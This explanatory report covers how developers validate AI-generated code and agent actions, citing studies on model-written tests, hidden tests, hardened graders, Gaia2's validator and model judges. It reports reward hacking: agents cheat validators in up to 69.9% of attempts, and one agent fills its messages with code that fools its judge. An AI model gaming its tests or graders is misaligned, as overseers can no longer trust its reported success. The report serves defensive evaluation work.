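Model-written tests are much less reliable when nobody removes the invalid ones. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the descriptions of coding requests, then ran the suites on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 56% of Claude Fable 5's suites, 42% of GLM-5.2's, 36% of Kimi K3's and 30% of GPT-5.6's. Some suites did not run, which may explain some of the failures.

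The low figures are compatible with the high share of valid tests in TestSuiteBench, because a single wrong test makes the suite reject a correct program. If 96% of tests are valid and their errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests accepts a correct program with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

Fable 5's suites also rejected only 13% of wrong implementations, while GLM-5.2's rejected 84%. These figures are very uncertain because they come from 7 and 20 projects respectively, but a suite that accepts more correct implementations may do so because it checks less.

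Agents that rely on their own tests tend to build on their mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of 20 related coding requests, the models completed 51% of the chains on average. They typically submitted their work once their own tests passed. If that work was wrong, the next request failed about twice as often. With an outside validator that flagged failed requests and allowed one repair, the models completed 59% of the chains.

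A model that writes tests while looking at faulty code may copy the code's wrong answers into them. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied 6,066 faulty programs written by five models. In their terms, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and detects the fault only if the test's expected answer also exposes the difference. For example, testing `is_leap` with 1900 triggers the fault caused by the missing century rule, but the test doesn't detect it if a model has copied the wrong answer, True, as the expected answer.

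Hamidi and colleagues built test suites that maximized line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score with the available tests. The suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only 1% to 2%. Detection improved by about 6.6% on average when a model wrote the expected answers from the task description, without access to the code.

These rates apply only to difficult faults, because the team kept the hardest one for each task and discarded those that at least a quarter of the tests exposed. Most of the models were also small. Even so, mutation testing had no consistent advantage over coverage here, possibly because ordinary mutants are small changes to existing code and so cannot represent a requirement that the code omits. TestSuiteBench avoids this limitation by starting from the requirements.

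Tests that trigger a bug will also detect it if their expected answers are right. A developer with a trustworthy reference solution can therefore let a model propose inputs, take the expected answers from the reference and discard any test that the reference fails. Without a reference, somebody has to check the expected answers against the request.

### Hidden tests, separate graders and checks of behaviour

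A validator with accurate tests can still fail if a model can read the expected answers or change the score. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) designed the benchmark in *Multi-step SWE* with this risk in mind. Each of its 69 tasks has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading an interpreter for the Lua programming language from version 5.1 to 5.5 one release at a time. The agent continues from its own code at each step.

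Many steps come with public tests that the agent can run, but the final grading mostly uses hidden cases, which catch programs that work only on the public ones. In one attempt at a web-page layout program, Claude Fable 5.1's code passed every public test but gave floating elements, which text flows around, the wrong size. Only two public cases covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

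Hiding tests reduces false accepts, and it nearly eliminated gaming in ImpossibleBench. But it also makes honest work harder. Cuadron and Gupta found that two models succeeded 4 to 5 percentage points more often when they could see the tests for earlier requests. Those tests helped the models avoid breaking existing features, but they also revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed. A good description should state any such name so that the model doesn't need a test to learn it.

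To protect the score, the validator copies the agent's work into a separate container and rebuilds the program from source. It then runs the program with restricted permissions, so the program cannot read the expected outputs or change the result. If the build fails or some tests don't run, the step scores zero. Zeng, Liu and Lin also attacked their own validators during development. After each successful attack, they added a check, then confirmed that the validator blocked the attack and still accepted the reference solution.

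Repeating this process helps. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combined a separate grader with repeated rounds of attack and repair on 102 command-line tasks. Together, these cut Opus 5's successful cheating from 69.9% to 12.1% of attempts, while its honest success rate fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%.

To avoid false rejects, the validators in Multi-step SWE, like those in DeepSWE, test a program's behavior through its external interface, such as its command line or file format, instead of checking its internal names. The few checks that inspect the source code enforce rules stated in the instructions, such as which programming language to use. Wherever possible, the instructions and tests come from the same public material, such as the Lua specification and its official tests. Engineers with at least five years' experience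 reviewed every task twice.

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model, and the best model succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts. Low scores are not surprising, because the tasks are long and every step must pass. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some instructions may be ambiguous and some validators faulty, and the 38 unsolved tasks are a sensible place to check for both problems.

### How Gaia2's developers tested their validator

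*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its validator compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a list of expected actions. Code checks the exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and the order and timing of the actions. A language model judges only free text, such as the wording of the reply.

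The team first tested the validator on altered copies of the reference answers. Some changes kept an answer correct and others made it wrong, so the team knew the right verdict in advance. Such tests are easy to repeat but cover only the mistakes that developers think of. The team therefore also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand and compared the validator with a language model that judged all the criteria by itself.

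| Validator | Agreement with human labels | Share of passes that were correct | Share of correct runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with a model for free text | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Judging by these figures, about a third of the runs were correct. The model alone must have accepted roughly a third of the wrong runs, and the combined validator fewer than 1%. Both used Llama 3.3 70B, so the improvement came from giving the model a narrower task.

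When Froger and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the share of correct runs that passed fell from 95% to 89%. They had written the judge's instructions with Llama, which may explain the drop. A developer should therefore repeat these tests after changing the judge.

The validator rejects a message sent through a different app from the one in the reference, even if the user would not mind. When the team used an early version of the validator to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code that the judge wrongly accepted. Adding a check on message style stopped this. A labelled sample contains only what agents did before it was collected, so developers need fresh samples during training.

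### Model judges, human review and formal proof

Some requirements are hard to test with code, such as whether a reply is polite or a program is easy to maintain. Others need a guarantee that no finite set of tests can give. Developers have three main ways to cover these requirements.

| Addition | Error it mainly reduces | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scored by a model | False accepts in areas that tests don't cover | Model calls for every artifact, and human labels to test the judge | Lenient judges miss faults, and strict ones reject correct work |
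| Human review | Both | Skilled people's time for every artifact | Reviewers disagree and can check only a sample |
| Formal proof | False accepts within the specification | Writing an exact specification and a proof | The specification may be wrong or incomplete |

Evidence from code review suggests caution about letting a model make the final decision on whether to accept an output. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but they were right only 53% of the time. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The wrong implementations were difficult cases, because the models that wrote them had already submitted them as finished.

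A judge can also notice a problem without changing its verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee company. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic validator had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the validator reported no failures, but people confirmed 23 defects.

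The system around the judge caused much of this. The validator rejected a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the judge's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The rubric had categories only for intent, personalisation and the company's tone of voice, and 113 of the 114 problems ended up under tone of voice.

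Connecting the scores to the verdict and adding the missing categories would clearly help, but might not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge was worst at problems that span several turns. For instance, a customer asks for the price of a coffee, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says "just confirm my order". The judge has to refer back to the earlier offer to check whether the agent confirmed the right order. The study covers one company's product, so its rates may not apply to other judges.

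Gaia2's results suggest using a model judge for narrow questions about free text and checking exact values with code. A developer can also use the judge to choose which artifacts a human reviewer should read. A false alarm then wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't cause correct work to be rejected.

Human reviewers can find both false accepts and false rejects, including those that involve unwritten requirements. They can also make mistakes, and METR's maintainers rejected some patches that their own projects had already adopted. In the largest review by Zhang and colleagues, reviewers flagged 147 suspected problems in the first round. Second-round reviewers tried to disprove them and confirmed 85. Reviewing everything twice is expensive, so most developers will have to limit double review to a sample of artifacts and the cases where other checks disagree.

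A formal proof shows that a program meets an exact specification for every possible input. A program called a proof checker verifies each step, so the developer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Checking is usually quick, but writing the specification and the proof can take far more work than writing tests.

A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the returned items be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof that it does so would be valid. The specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

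In the expense claim, a proof could show that a program always calculates the total correctly, but not that the user bought the train ticket from SBB. That fact comes from the conversation, and a proof about the program cannot confirm that someone copied it correctly into the specification. Developers can test a specification with known right and wrong answers, just as they test a validator. In the sorting example, testing the specification with an empty answer would have exposed the gap.
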